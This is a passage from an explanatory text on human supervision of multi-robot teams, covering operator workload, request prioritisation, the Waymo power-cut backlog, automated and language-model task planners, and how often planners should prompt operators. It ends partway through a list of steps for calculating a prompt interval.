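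The pairs did have more attention to spare. Each member answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and rated the mental activity 36% lower. Whetten and colleagues call this spare capacity, and their simulations suggest that operators may do better when they work below their maximum. Some spare capacity is useful even on an ordinary day. In the queue calculation, the wait stays near a minute because the operator is idle for 40% of the mission, and adding robots to fill that time would make the wait longer.

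### Choosing which request to answer first

Answering requests in order of arrival treats the robots equally, but it can harm the mission. The example below lists three requests in order of arrival, with invented figures for the harm of waiting.

| Request | Time to answer | Harm per minute of waiting | Harm per minute divided by minutes to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 5 is stuck in a stairwell | 120 seconds | 1 | 0.5 |
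| Drone 2 wants a route confirmed | 20 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| Drone 6 may have found a survivor | 40 seconds | 4 | 6 |

Handling the requests in order of arrival causes 11.3 units of harm from waiting, mostly because drone 6 waits behind the other two. The best order starts with the request that has the highest figure in the last column, and reduces the total to 1.7. If every request were equally urgent, this rule would put the shortest first.

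Putting requests in a good order may help operators less than calculations predict. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments. In the first, operators saw alarms for all the robots in trouble at once, one alarm at a time in order of arrival, or no alarms. The second compared the first two displays with one that showed the shortest job first. In both experiments, operators did worse than predicted when the system directed their attention. The researchers suggest that switching to a task is harder when someone else has chosen it. It might therefore be better for a display to recommend one request and leave the others visible.

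Sorting a queue also leaves out robots that haven't asked for help yet. If drone 3 is likely to get stuck soon, an operator may do well to check on it now. Mathematicians call this kind of allocation a restless bandit problem, after slot machines whose odds keep changing even when nobody is playing them. Solving it exactly requires considering every combination of the robots' conditions. If each of 14 robots could be working, struggling or stuck, there would be 3¹⁴, or almost 4.8 million, combinations.

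The Whittle index avoids this because it is computed for one robot at a time. For each state the robot can be in, the index is the reward for neglecting the robot that would make neglect exactly as good as helping it. The operator then helps the robot with the highest index. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2022) derived conditions under which this index is valid for robots that may get stuck. In their simulations, allocating help by the index came close to the best possible allocation.

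Software can also learn an allocation by trial and error. According to *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, ATA-HRL uses reinforcement learning to reassign tasks and choose autonomy levels in teams with several people and robots, and it outperformed schemes with fixed autonomy when mission conditions changed. However, a learned allocation depends on its training missions and may do badly in a surge of requests unlike any in those missions.

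### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But their requests for confirmation surged, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

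Waymo later told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. A car that asks for confirmation waits until an agent answers, with no time limit after which it decides for itself. This protects against a dangerous guess, and agents usually answer promptly, but that day cars were left waiting in the middle of the road.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. According to the county transportation authority's summary of the same hearing (SFCTA, 2026), people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the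 summary.

The people trying to move the cars then had to wait in a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

The average workload would not have predicted this backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 40-second answer, the invented figure used above, and the requests had been spread evenly over 11 hours, they would have kept only about seven agents busy. The backlog must have come from requests bunching together, much longer answers, other kinds of request, or some mixture of these. Waymo hasn't published the figures that would show which.

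Bunched requests lengthen waits even when the operator's average workload stays the same. If each of the six search drones asks for help independently every 10 minutes on average, one operator has a utilization of 40% and the mean wait is 27 seconds. If dust from aftershocks makes all six ask together once every 10 minutes, utilization is still 40%, but the mean wait is 100 seconds and the last drone waits 200. Staffing based on average workload would assign the same number of operators in both cases.

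Emergencies also tend to slow answers and create more requests. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. It warned that this is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Agents who answer requests in order of arrival could start with a car that has no room to move.

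Two months later, Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The agents answer requests and don't monitor cars continuously. If each answer takes 40 seconds, an agent can keep up with 43 cars only if each car requests help at most once every 29 minutes, and less often if the agent is to have any spare capacity.

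Nobody outside Waymo can say how close its agents are to that limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven driverless-car companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty.

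More agents would help, but Waymo has also reduced its cars' need to contact them. Its director of product management told the city hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars at dark lights don't need to contact an agent. One message replaces hundreds of requests. An operator could likewise answer "is this dust safe to fly through?" once for all six drones. Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a system for triaging problems.

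When robots share an operator's answer, any mistake in it reaches all of them. Even a single wrong answer can be dangerous. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Fleet-wide permission also removes the operator's check at unusual junctions. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that no longer asks for help when traffic lights are out has to recognise those intersections itself.

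## Changing a task plan together with an automated planner

Answering a help request usually affects one robot, but changing the task plan can affect all of them, because a drone sent to the bridge can't search the school at the same time. Operators therefore usually change one part of the plan and let an automated planner rearrange the rest.

A planner takes a list of tasks, a list of available robots and an objective function, a rule that scores each possible plan. It then searches for the plan with the best score. An operator can add or remove tasks, lock part of the assignment, change the objective function, or reject the finished plan.

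Most planners produce a good plan rather than the best one because finding the best takes too long. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares a planner of this kind with an exact method. The planner's routes were 31% longer than the shortest possible with nine tasks and 20% longer with twelve. But it found them in less than a tenth of a second, while the exact method took 4 seconds with nine tasks and 33 with twelve. With 15 tasks, the exact method could not confirm a best plan within ten minutes.

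### Bidding for tasks

In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, robots divide tasks by auction, without an auctioneer. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe two phases that alternate until the assignment stops changing:

1. Each robot selects the tasks that would add most to its own plan and bids for them. Its bid is the amount by which a task would raise its plan's score.
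2. Neighbouring robots exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder.

A robot that loses a task also drops any tasks it added after that one, because it calculated their value assuming it would also do the lost task. It then bids again.

Suppose drone 4 fails, leaving a bridge and a chapel without a drone. Drone 5 is nearest to the bridge, but going there would delay its scan of the flats, so the bridge would add only 6 points to its plan, compared with 8 to drone 2's. Both drones bid, and drone 2 wins. Drone 5 then bids 5 points for the chapel. Drone 2, which now has the bridge to inspect, would gain only 3 from the chapel, so drone 5 gets it and the auction ends.

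The drones need to know one another's bids to settle the auction, but not one another's positions or routes. The algorithm never gives one task to two robots, as long as messages can reach every robot, directly or through others. If an earthquake split the network, each half of the team might send a drone to the bridge. Cummings and colleagues' software could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second.

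A plan without conflicts can still be inefficient. In simulations with four robots and 10 to 30 tasks, Li and colleagues found that missions finished 27% sooner on average with their planner than with the bundle algorithm. Their planner groups tasks by the length of the path around obstacles, so it avoids grouping two tasks on opposite sides of a long wall.

### Exchanging messages about value

The planner that Ramchurn and colleagues used in Southampton runs a different algorithm, max-sum. It builds a graph that links each drone to the tasks it could do, and then passes messages along the links in both directions. If xᵢ is a possible choice for drone i, the message from drone i to task j is

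qᵢ→ⱼ(xᵢ) = αᵢ→ⱼ + Σₖ rₖ→ᵢ(xᵢ)

where k runs over the other tasks linked to the drone. The message from task j to drone i is

rⱼ→ᵢ(xᵢ) = max [Uⱼ(xⱼ) + Σₖ qₖ→ⱼ(xₖ)]

where k runs over the other drones linked to the task, and the maximum covers every combination of those drones' choices. Uⱼ is the value of task j under a given combination of choices, xⱼ, based on travel time, priority and suitability. The constant α makes each drone's message sum to zero over its choices, which stops the numbers from growing as messages circulate.

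A task's message gives the best result available for each choice the drone could make. A drone's message to a task passes on what the other tasks' messages contained. Finally, each drone adds up the messages it has received and takes the choice with the highest total.

The table gives invented flight times in minutes for three drones and three points. Each drone must visit one point, and the planner tries to minimise total flight time.

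| | School | Bridge | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Drone 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The best plan sends drone 1 to the school, drone 2 to the bridge and drone 3 to the clinic, for a total of 8 minutes. Once the messages stop changing, drone 1's total for each choice should be the lowest the whole team can achieve given that choice: 8 minutes if it takes the school, 13 if it takes the bridge and 17 if it takes the clinic. It picks the school without working out a complete plan.

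These totals are exact only if the graph has no loops. Three drones that can all reach the same three points create loops, so the software must either remove some links first or compute approximate totals. Finding the maximum takes the most computation, and that computation grows exponentially with the number of drones linked to a task. Ramchurn and colleagues ran that step on a base station and the additions on the drones.

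### Fixing one assignment

Suppose the operator wants drone 1 to go to the bridge because the route there would cross collapsed shops that nobody has filmed. Standard max-sum cannot accept part of a plan from a person, so Ramchurn and colleagues added a way to do this. When the operator clicks on drone 1 and then on the bridge, the software deletes drone 1's links to the school and the clinic. The messages circulate again, and the other drones adapt.

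Two plans are now possible. If drone 2 takes the school and drone 3 stays with the clinic, the total flight time is 16 minutes. If drone 2 takes the clinic and drone 3 takes the school, it is 13 minutes. The planner chooses the 13-minute plan, so the operator's request adds 5 minutes of flight. Swapping drones 1 and 2 by hand would have added 8.

The operator moved only one drone but now sees three new destinations. The Southampton volunteers sometimes disagreed with the planner's assignments for the remaining drones and changed those by hand as well. Each extra manual assignment leaves the planner less to optimise, and in this example, assigning a second drone by hand settles the whole plan.

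The same method makes a new plan when a drone fails. The software removes the drone from the graph, and passing messages over the remaining graph produces the new plan. Ramchurn and colleagues required a person to check this plan, change it if necessary and start it.

### The Southampton experiment

To test shared planning, Ramchurn and colleagues paired 40 people, with one person in each pair at the planning map and the other at the camera feeds. Each pair directed six simulated drones in four runs of up to ten minutes, searching for 20 targets with only rough hints about their locations. The pair assigned every drone by hand in two runs, and in the other two the max-sum algorithm proposed assignments that they could change. With each method, the pair completed one run without losses and then one in which three drones dropped out at unexpected times.

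| Average result | By hand | Shared with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments made by hand, no drones lost | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Assignments made by hand, three drones lost | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Tasks completed, three drones lost | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Workload of the person at the map, no drones lost | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Workload of the person at the map, three drones lost | 31.0 | 29.9 |

Shared planning clearly reduced the number of clicks people made, whether or not drones dropped out. When drones did drop out, it saved an average of 32 clicks. But people did not find significantly more targets with the planner's help (p = 0.64).

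The paper's abstract reports "lower workloads and better performance in re-planning tasks", which sounds stronger than these results. Workload was lower only when drones were lost, and then by about one point on a 100-point scale. Without losses, it was six points higher. The statistical test supports the claim that the difference in workload depended on whether drones were lost, but it doesn't establish that the one-point drop was real.

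The evidence that shared planning improves performance is that pairs completed more tasks after losses, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). It was significant only for tasks that consisted of flying to a single point. The number of tasks completed with shared planning also varied widely between pairs (mean 5.9, standard deviation 8.1), so a few pairs may account for much of the gain.

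Half the pairs began with manual planning and half with shared planning, and this order significantly affected how the two methods compared on targets found. Performance declined over the session, which Ramchurn and colleagues attribute to fatigue. Fatigue should affect the two methods about equally, because equal numbers of pairs started with each. But the run without losses always came first, so fatigue may explain some of the apparent harm from losing drones.

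The volunteers also found tactics that the designers had not planned. Some sent two drones to an important area so that, if one dropped out, the planner would pass its task to the other. One participant wanted to tell the planner in advance what to do if a particular drone failed. Ramchurn and colleagues concluded that giving people simple capabilities to combine may work better than programming every contingency into the planner.

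### Testing a change before making it

OPS-USERS, a planning system and simulator that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed with Aurora Flight Sciences, has a display that shows the operator the downsides of a change to the plan before they commit to it. One operator supervises a boat, two unarmed aircraft and one armed aircraft, which search for targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. The operator chooses which tasks go in the plan but can't assign them to particular vehicles. The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves using the bundle algorithm.

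The display, called the schedule comparison tool, shows three shapes side by side: a gray one for the current plan, a green one for the planner's proposal and a blue one for a working copy that the operator can change. In each shape, a grid shows how much ground the vehicles would search, and bars show what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do. Fuller colour indicates a better plan.

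If the planner's proposal for the earthquake search left out the bridge, the operator could test adding it:

1. The operator opens the display, where the working copy starts out identical to the proposal.
2. The operator drags the bridge inspection into a triangle marked "assign", and a planner at the ground station tries to fit it in.
3. If it succeeds, the blue shape changes. The high-priority bar might fill up while the grid loses some of its colour.
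4. If it fails, the task pops back out of the triangle. There may be too little time or fuel, or more important tasks may be in the way.
5. The operator accepts the working copy, accepts the original proposal or keeps the current plan.

No vehicle gets new orders until the last step, so a bad idea costs only the operator's time.

Cummings and colleagues compared operators who edited plans with one who accepted every proposal and never added a search task. The experiment also varied how often the planner prompted people. The operators who edited plans changed about 30% of the proposals. They found up to 50% more targets and covered up to 30% more ground, but did not measurably improve the tracking of known targets or the destruction of hostile ones. Deciding where to look next draws more on judgement than tracking does, since tracking depends on rapid calculation.

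The gain is probably smaller for operators in general, because the comparison used only the 9 of 31 participants who reviewed plans when the system prompted them, and they performed better than the rest. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of the display from the benefit of adding search tasks on the map.

Outdoor conditions bring problems that a simulator can leave out. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) reports flight tests of human-computer scheduling that examined the effects of vehicle failures and an uncertain environment.

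### Changing the planner's goals

Adding tasks one by one is slow when the mission's purpose changes, for example from finding survivors to watching over those already found. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the planner's scoring rule instead. Their version of OPS-USERS offered five goals: covering new ground, doing the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

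A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05. Destroying targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would never schedule an attack without being asked. The researchers let users only turn each goal on or off because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

Suppose plan A for the earthquake search would cover 80% of the unsearched ground and complete 40% of the operator's tasks, while plan B would cover 50% and complete 90%. If the planner adds up the weighted shares, the scores are:

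| Goals selected | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| New ground | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Operator's tasks | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Both | 1.20 | 1.40 |

Thirty people took part in the experiment. Ten had a planner with fixed goals, ten could select one goal at a time, and ten could select any combination. Each person completed two 20-minute missions, one in which the orders stayed the same and one in which new orders arrived every five minutes.

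Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three groups, but people who could combine goals had better awareness of the situation. They reclassified targets better than the fixed-goal group when new intelligence came in. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than both other groups, though one of these differences narrowly missed significance. The extra control did not increase utilization.

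People limited to one goal changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals. The orders usually contained several aims, so the single-goal group had to keep switching. The restriction helped when one aim mattered most. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when the priority was to find new targets, the single-goal group found the most.

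But three people in the single-goal group destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other two groups did. If all 30 people had been equally likely to break the rule, all three violators would fall in the single-goal group only about 3% of the time. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant switching led to mistakes, but they could not rule out inexperience, poor training or poor design. Every launch needed the operator's approval, so the planner alone could not have broken the rule.

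People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their results were no better. One of them still complained that the planner made some obviously poor decisions and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

Adjustable goals may not raise scores, perhaps partly because operators consider factors that the scores leave out. In an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, six participants produced the best plans, judged by target value and mission time, when they could not adjust the planner's weights. Interviews showed that they had also been considering risk, which the official measures left out. Scoring a search only by its speed would likewise treat an operator's decision to send a drone the long way round to film the collapsed shops as a mistake.

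Operators found more targets when their orders kept changing, whichever of the three interfaces they used, and the overall increase was 11%. Clare and colleagues think the new orders may have helped by reminding people of their goals. If so, a short message restating the priorities might provide some of the benefit that designers hope to get from new controls.

### A planner that takes the initiative

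OPS-USERS prompts the operator when it has a better plan, and the operator evaluates that plan. In *The MMP*, Strenzke and Schulte of the Bundeswehr University Munich describe software that also evaluates the operator's plan. They designed it for a helicopter commander who directs three drones that scout the route ahead. The commander enters the drones' tasks one at a time, and the software alerts the commander only when it detects or predicts a mistake.

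The software runs two copies of a planner. One copy must keep every task the commander has entered and fills in whatever is missing, which gives an estimate of the plan the commander has in mind. The other ignores those tasks and plans from the mission orders alone. The software can then compare the two plans on a combined measure of risk to the crew, risk to the aircraft, departures from the orders and distance flown.

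For the three search drones, the first copy would keep drone 1 at the bridge and produce a plan with 13 minutes of flight, while the free copy would produce one with 8. The plans differ by 5 minutes, so the software would propose sending drone 1 back to the school if the designers set the threshold for intervening at 4 minutes, but not if they set it at 6. The comparison can't show whether the operator made a mistake or wanted to film the shops. A low threshold therefore causes the software to interrupt operators who have information the planner lacks, while a high one lets real errors pass.

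The free plan may also be worse than the plan built on the human's choices if the planner has not searched long enough. A full mission plan had about 75 steps, and even with 12 searches running in parallel, the planner needed 20 to 30 seconds to find one that satisfied its developers. In one example, the free plan had the higher cost after 16 seconds of searching. The software therefore needs a second threshold, the time it must wait before comparing costs. Strenzke and Schulte suggest 20 seconds as a possible value, but drones in flight may not have that long.

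As described, the system proposed whole new plans only in special cases. More often, it alerted the commander that a drone needed another task, suggested one if asked, and added it once the commander accepted. Four German Army helicopter pilots who tried the system rated these proposals as rather useful and as slightly lowering their workload. The ratings don't measure whether the missions went better.

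Strenzke and Schulte also acknowledge that the planner starts from scratch after every change. Two successive proposals may differ in many details, so an operator who has just understood one plan may have to study another.

### Changing a plan in ordinary language

In several planners from 2025 and 2026, operators can type or speak a change instead of looking for the right control. Some of these planners use a language model only to translate the request. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to building sites. If a supervisor reports that rain has stopped outdoor work, the model changes the constraints in a mathematical planning problem, and a conventional solver calculates the new assignment. The best models extracted constraints and numbers with over 97% accuracy.

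The model used by Li and colleagues classifies each instruction as a new task, a new obstacle or a change of priority. They tested it on 90 instructions, many deliberately vague, and it misread seven. One of these was "There is a new situation near (7, 15) that needs attention", which the model took for an obstacle although the researchers meant a new task. The system asks for missing details and shows the operator its interpretation before changing the plan, to prevent such errors from reaching the robots.

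Translation added little delay. When eight people tried the system, it generally reacted in less time than they took to write an instruction. For a new task, the model took about 2 to 4 seconds and the planner another 1 to 3. For an obstacle or a new priority, the planner took at most a few hundredths of a second.

When a plan changed during a mission, the robots could lose more time than the software. Li and colleagues compared missions in which a person introduced a change partway through with missions in which the planner had the information from the start. Late changes made mission times more variable, and a new priority sometimes forced robots to abandon routes they had already begun. A faster interface would not remove these effects, because they result from learning the information late.

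In other systems, the language model writes the plan itself. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) lists typical faults when a single model does all the work: it invents preconditions, orders tasks inconsistently and reasons less well about long plans.

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* measured how much checking a language model's plans improves them. In the system it tested, operators tell two robot arms how to take apart a car battery. They can dictate the full order of steps, give part of it or name only a goal, and they can interrupt with a new instruction. A single run of the model produced a fully correct plan 76.1% of the time. The researchers then generated six candidate plans, had the model choose a valid one, and used ordinary software to delete any object that wasn't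 in the scene. This raised the figure to 82.4% but increased the average delay from 5.6 to 32.7 seconds.

More than one plan in six was still wrong, so an operator would need to review each one. In a pilot study, seven people without robot experience reviewed each plan before starting the arms, and all 14 of their requests led to the plans they intended. They took 198 seconds on average to reach a plan they were ready to start. An expert working by hand took 300 seconds, but this comparison is rough because the pilot had no control group.

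Newer systems also decide when to replan. In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025), a report from a robot or a person can trigger a new plan, and the language model reconsiders only unfinished tasks. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) deals with missions that have no clear end, such as evacuating people from a wildfire. Its system prompts the model again when tasks or events require it or when information becomes stale. Software checks each plan and reports any problems to the model.

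A translator can pass on only instructions that the planner can represent. With Li and colleagues' three kinds of instruction, an operator could turn a rumour about a cellar into a new task. But a request to approach the cellar from the south, to film the riverbank on the way, fits none of the three. A model that writes the whole plan might accept this request, but the operator would then have to check the rest of the plan for mistakes.

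## Choosing how often the planner asks for attention

OPS-USERS, the MIT system whose operators review and edit proposed schedules, can produce a new plan about every ten seconds, too often for anyone to review them all. Each replan prompt takes the operator away from the map, the camera feeds or a robot's help request, and returning to that task takes time.

Too few prompts also do harm. OPS-USERS releases new tasks to its vehicles only after the operator approves a plan, so a newly found target may wait until the next review. This delay is usually less serious than an unanswered help request, because the vehicles keep following the last approved plan and can still swap tasks among themselves.

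### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) compared three rates of prompting. Each person ran three ten-minute missions, with a prompt about every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. At each prompt, a button turned green and a sound played. The system held back any better plans it found between prompts. People could ignore a prompt, and could open the planning display whenever they liked.

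Rapid replanning raised workload and lowered overall system performance. But only 9 of the 31 participants followed the instruction to look at the planner's proposal at each prompt. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts and performed significantly worse. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly when they chose increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

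This doesn't prove that following prompts improves performance, because the participants decided for themselves whether to follow them. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants who disliked uncrewed aircraft also tended to perform poorly. People who were comfortable with the system may have both followed its prompts and used it well.

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, reports that even the nine replanned more often than they were prompted to at the longest interval, 120 seconds. Designers therefore can't assume that operators will replan less if prompts are less frequent.

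### What the 50% figure can show

Cummings and colleagues later compared these nine plan editors with an operator who accepted every plan. One person played that operator for 27 missions, nine at each interval, and usually accepted a plan within half a second. The gains in searching depended partly on the interval.

| Measure | The nine, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
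| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time for which vehicles tracked known targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No significant difference |

The nine had little room to improve tracking, because the planner already kept track of targets for 79% to 99% of the time.

The gap in area searched closed at 120 seconds because the obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as prompts became rarer. Vehicles in this system search in their spare time. When plans came less often, they probably received other tasks later and so spent longer searching. Part of the 30% gain may therefore come from people making up for prompts that were too frequent for the planner. The gain in targets found is more convincing because it lasted at every interval. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people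 were better at judging where to look and when to revisit an area.

The main problem with the 50% figure is that the researchers picked out the nine people after the experiment. If the other 22 had matched the obedient operator, the average gain across all 31 people would have been at most about 15%. Some of the 22 may have done worse, which would lower the average further.

Using a single person as the baseline is a smaller problem than it seems because accepting every plan takes no judgement, so the 27 missions mostly measured the planner. They don't show how well a typical operator told to accept every plan would do, since that operator would respond more slowly and might become distracted.

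The figure is good evidence that capable, cooperative people can greatly improve this planner's search for targets. It is not an estimate of how much an average operator would help. It also doesn't show how often the planner should prompt operators, because both sides of the comparison received prompts at the same rates.

### Letting operators set the interval

In a later study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), the researchers let 29 operators set the interval between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. The operators, who had all practised on the simulator beforehand, each ran three 15-minute missions, with the interval initially set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

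Operators changed the setting in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%.

| Starting interval | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never changed it, out of 29 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Median interval over the mission | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Mean interval over the mission | 65 seconds | 70 seconds | 102 seconds |

Clare and colleagues call the starting value's influence on operators' settings a framing effect. Some of that influence may be inertia, since a busy operator may never change the setting. Either way, the designer's default largely determines how often many operators receive prompts.

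The default also seemed to affect the results. People found the fewest targets, and their vehicles tracked targets for the least time, in missions with a 30-second default. People destroyed the most hostile targets in missions with a 45-second default.

It is unclear why the starting value mattered. The average interval that people set did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance, and the starting value did not affect how often, on average, they opened the planning display. Frequent prompts may distract people even when they don't act on them. Differences between scenarios could also explain the effect if certain scenarios tended to go with certain starting values. Each mission used a different scenario, though the researchers describe them as similar in difficulty.

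An early report on the dial, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* by Maere, Clare and Cummings, found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. The best interval may therefore depend on which task matters most. In the earthquake search, frequent replanning might help drones reach new sightings quickly but make them worse at watching survivors they have already found.

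The dial's clearest benefit was to workload. More frequent prompts had made operators busier when the intervals were fixed, but with the dial, utilization was about the same whatever the starting value. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign that people regulated their own workload. The dial did not improve performance overall.

### Warnings about busy periods ahead

A planner can also ask for attention by warning of problems later in the schedule. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested such a warning with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones on a tight schedule of strikes. Each person used one of four displays:

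- a table of times
- a coloured timeline of the next 15 minutes
- the timeline with a forecast, which highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested which deadline to postpone
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator could veto

Each participant flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 changes to the orders and one with 13. With 7 changes, performance did not differ significantly between displays. With 13, those with the forecast scored worst on average.

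Mitchell and colleagues think the forecast encouraged operators to perfect the whole schedule while drones needed immediate attention. Operators kept asking to postpone a deadline until the request was granted, and rarely considered how the change would affect later targets. Even the software's suggestion sometimes removed one clash by creating another.

With only three people per display, one or two poor planners could have produced this result. Only the group with automatic arming and firing scored significantly higher than the forecast group.

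The study's figures on waiting support the explanation, however. In the busier missions, 72% of the drones' waiting time occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything, and only 11% because the operator was busy with another drone. A forecast that keeps the operator looking at the distant part of a timeline could easily increase the waiting caused by not noticing.

For the six search drones, the planner should probably warn only about problems it expects in the next few minutes. If it predicts that drones 2 and 5 will both need help in 15 minutes, the plan will probably have changed by then.

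### Missions with too little to do

Late in a long search, the planner may have almost nothing to ask. Hart studied this situation in four-hour missions with slow vehicles and four targets, one of which became detectable each hour. The planner prompted each person every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, phones and internet access. Thirty of the 39 participants produced usable data.

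The missions required people to be busy for only 1.9% of the time on average, but they were actually busy for 11.4%. They added search tasks and opened the planning display without a prompt. Prompting every 10 minutes instead of every 30 raised the required work from 1.6% to 2.4% of the mission, but did not significantly change the total time people were busy.

The extra activity did not keep people attentive. On average, they gave the mission their full attention 34% of the time, did something else while watching it 22% of the time, and were completely distracted 44% of the time. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. Yet *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, a journal article on the experiment, reports that reaction times to the system's events generally decreased over the four hours, possibly because people became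 quicker with practice.

Operators who interacted more with the system tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. Hart attributes the poorer tracking to operators interrupting the automation. Giving bored operators extra planning work could therefore harm the parts of a mission that the planner handles best.

Some distracted people still did well. The best performer concentrated on the mission 75% of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument but turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour.

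In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to encourage the runner-up's habit with chimes. Nine people each completed one four-hour mission with the chimes and one without. The chimes followed a preset schedule, coming more often at some times than at others. They made no significant difference to performance or attention, and some people were confused to hear an alert when they were already working on the mission.

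These participants were distracted only 12% of the time, so most had little need of a reminder. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that the chimes helped the most distracted person, who scored above the group average with them and below it without them. But that person's own score was higher in the second mission, which had no chimes, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers propose studying alerts that depend on the operator's behaviour or the mission's tasks.

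### Prompts triggered by events or better plans

In normal use, OPS-USERS prompts the operator when it predicts that a new plan would perform at least 10% better than the current one. In the prompting experiments, the researchers replaced this rule with prompts at regular intervals to control the workload. The experiments therefore don't show whether 10% is a good threshold, or whether a threshold works better than regular prompts.

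A threshold seems sensible because, as Cummings and colleagues note, a planner will rate a plan as better even if it gains only 1%, while the people in charge may consider the current plan good enough. Strenzke and Schulte's helicopter software intervened only when plans differed by a minimum amount.

A percentage threshold alone can miss urgent changes, however. Suppose drone 4 fails and its replacement has to inspect a bridge where a rescue crew is waiting. The new plan might improve the total score by only 6%, because most of the other tasks stay the same. Designers could let certain events, such as losing a drone or finding a likely survivor, trigger a prompt whatever the size of the improvement. They would still need to compare this approach with a simple timer, since a timer did about as well as a more complicated trigger in the Air Force experiment on changing autonomy levels.

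### Calculating a first interval

Designers can use utilization to estimate the shortest interval between prompts that an operator can handle. Cummings and colleagues say performance can drop significantly when utilization exceeds 70%, citing a queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' work and a study of networked command settings. In their own experiment, the nine people who followed the prompts averaged 44%.

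The calculation has four steps:

1. Run exercises without replan prompts and measure the operator's utilization during the busiest ten minutes. An average over the whole mission would hide surges.
2. Measure how long the operator takes to review a plan, including time spent editing it.
3. Choose a ceiling for utilization, no higher than 70%.
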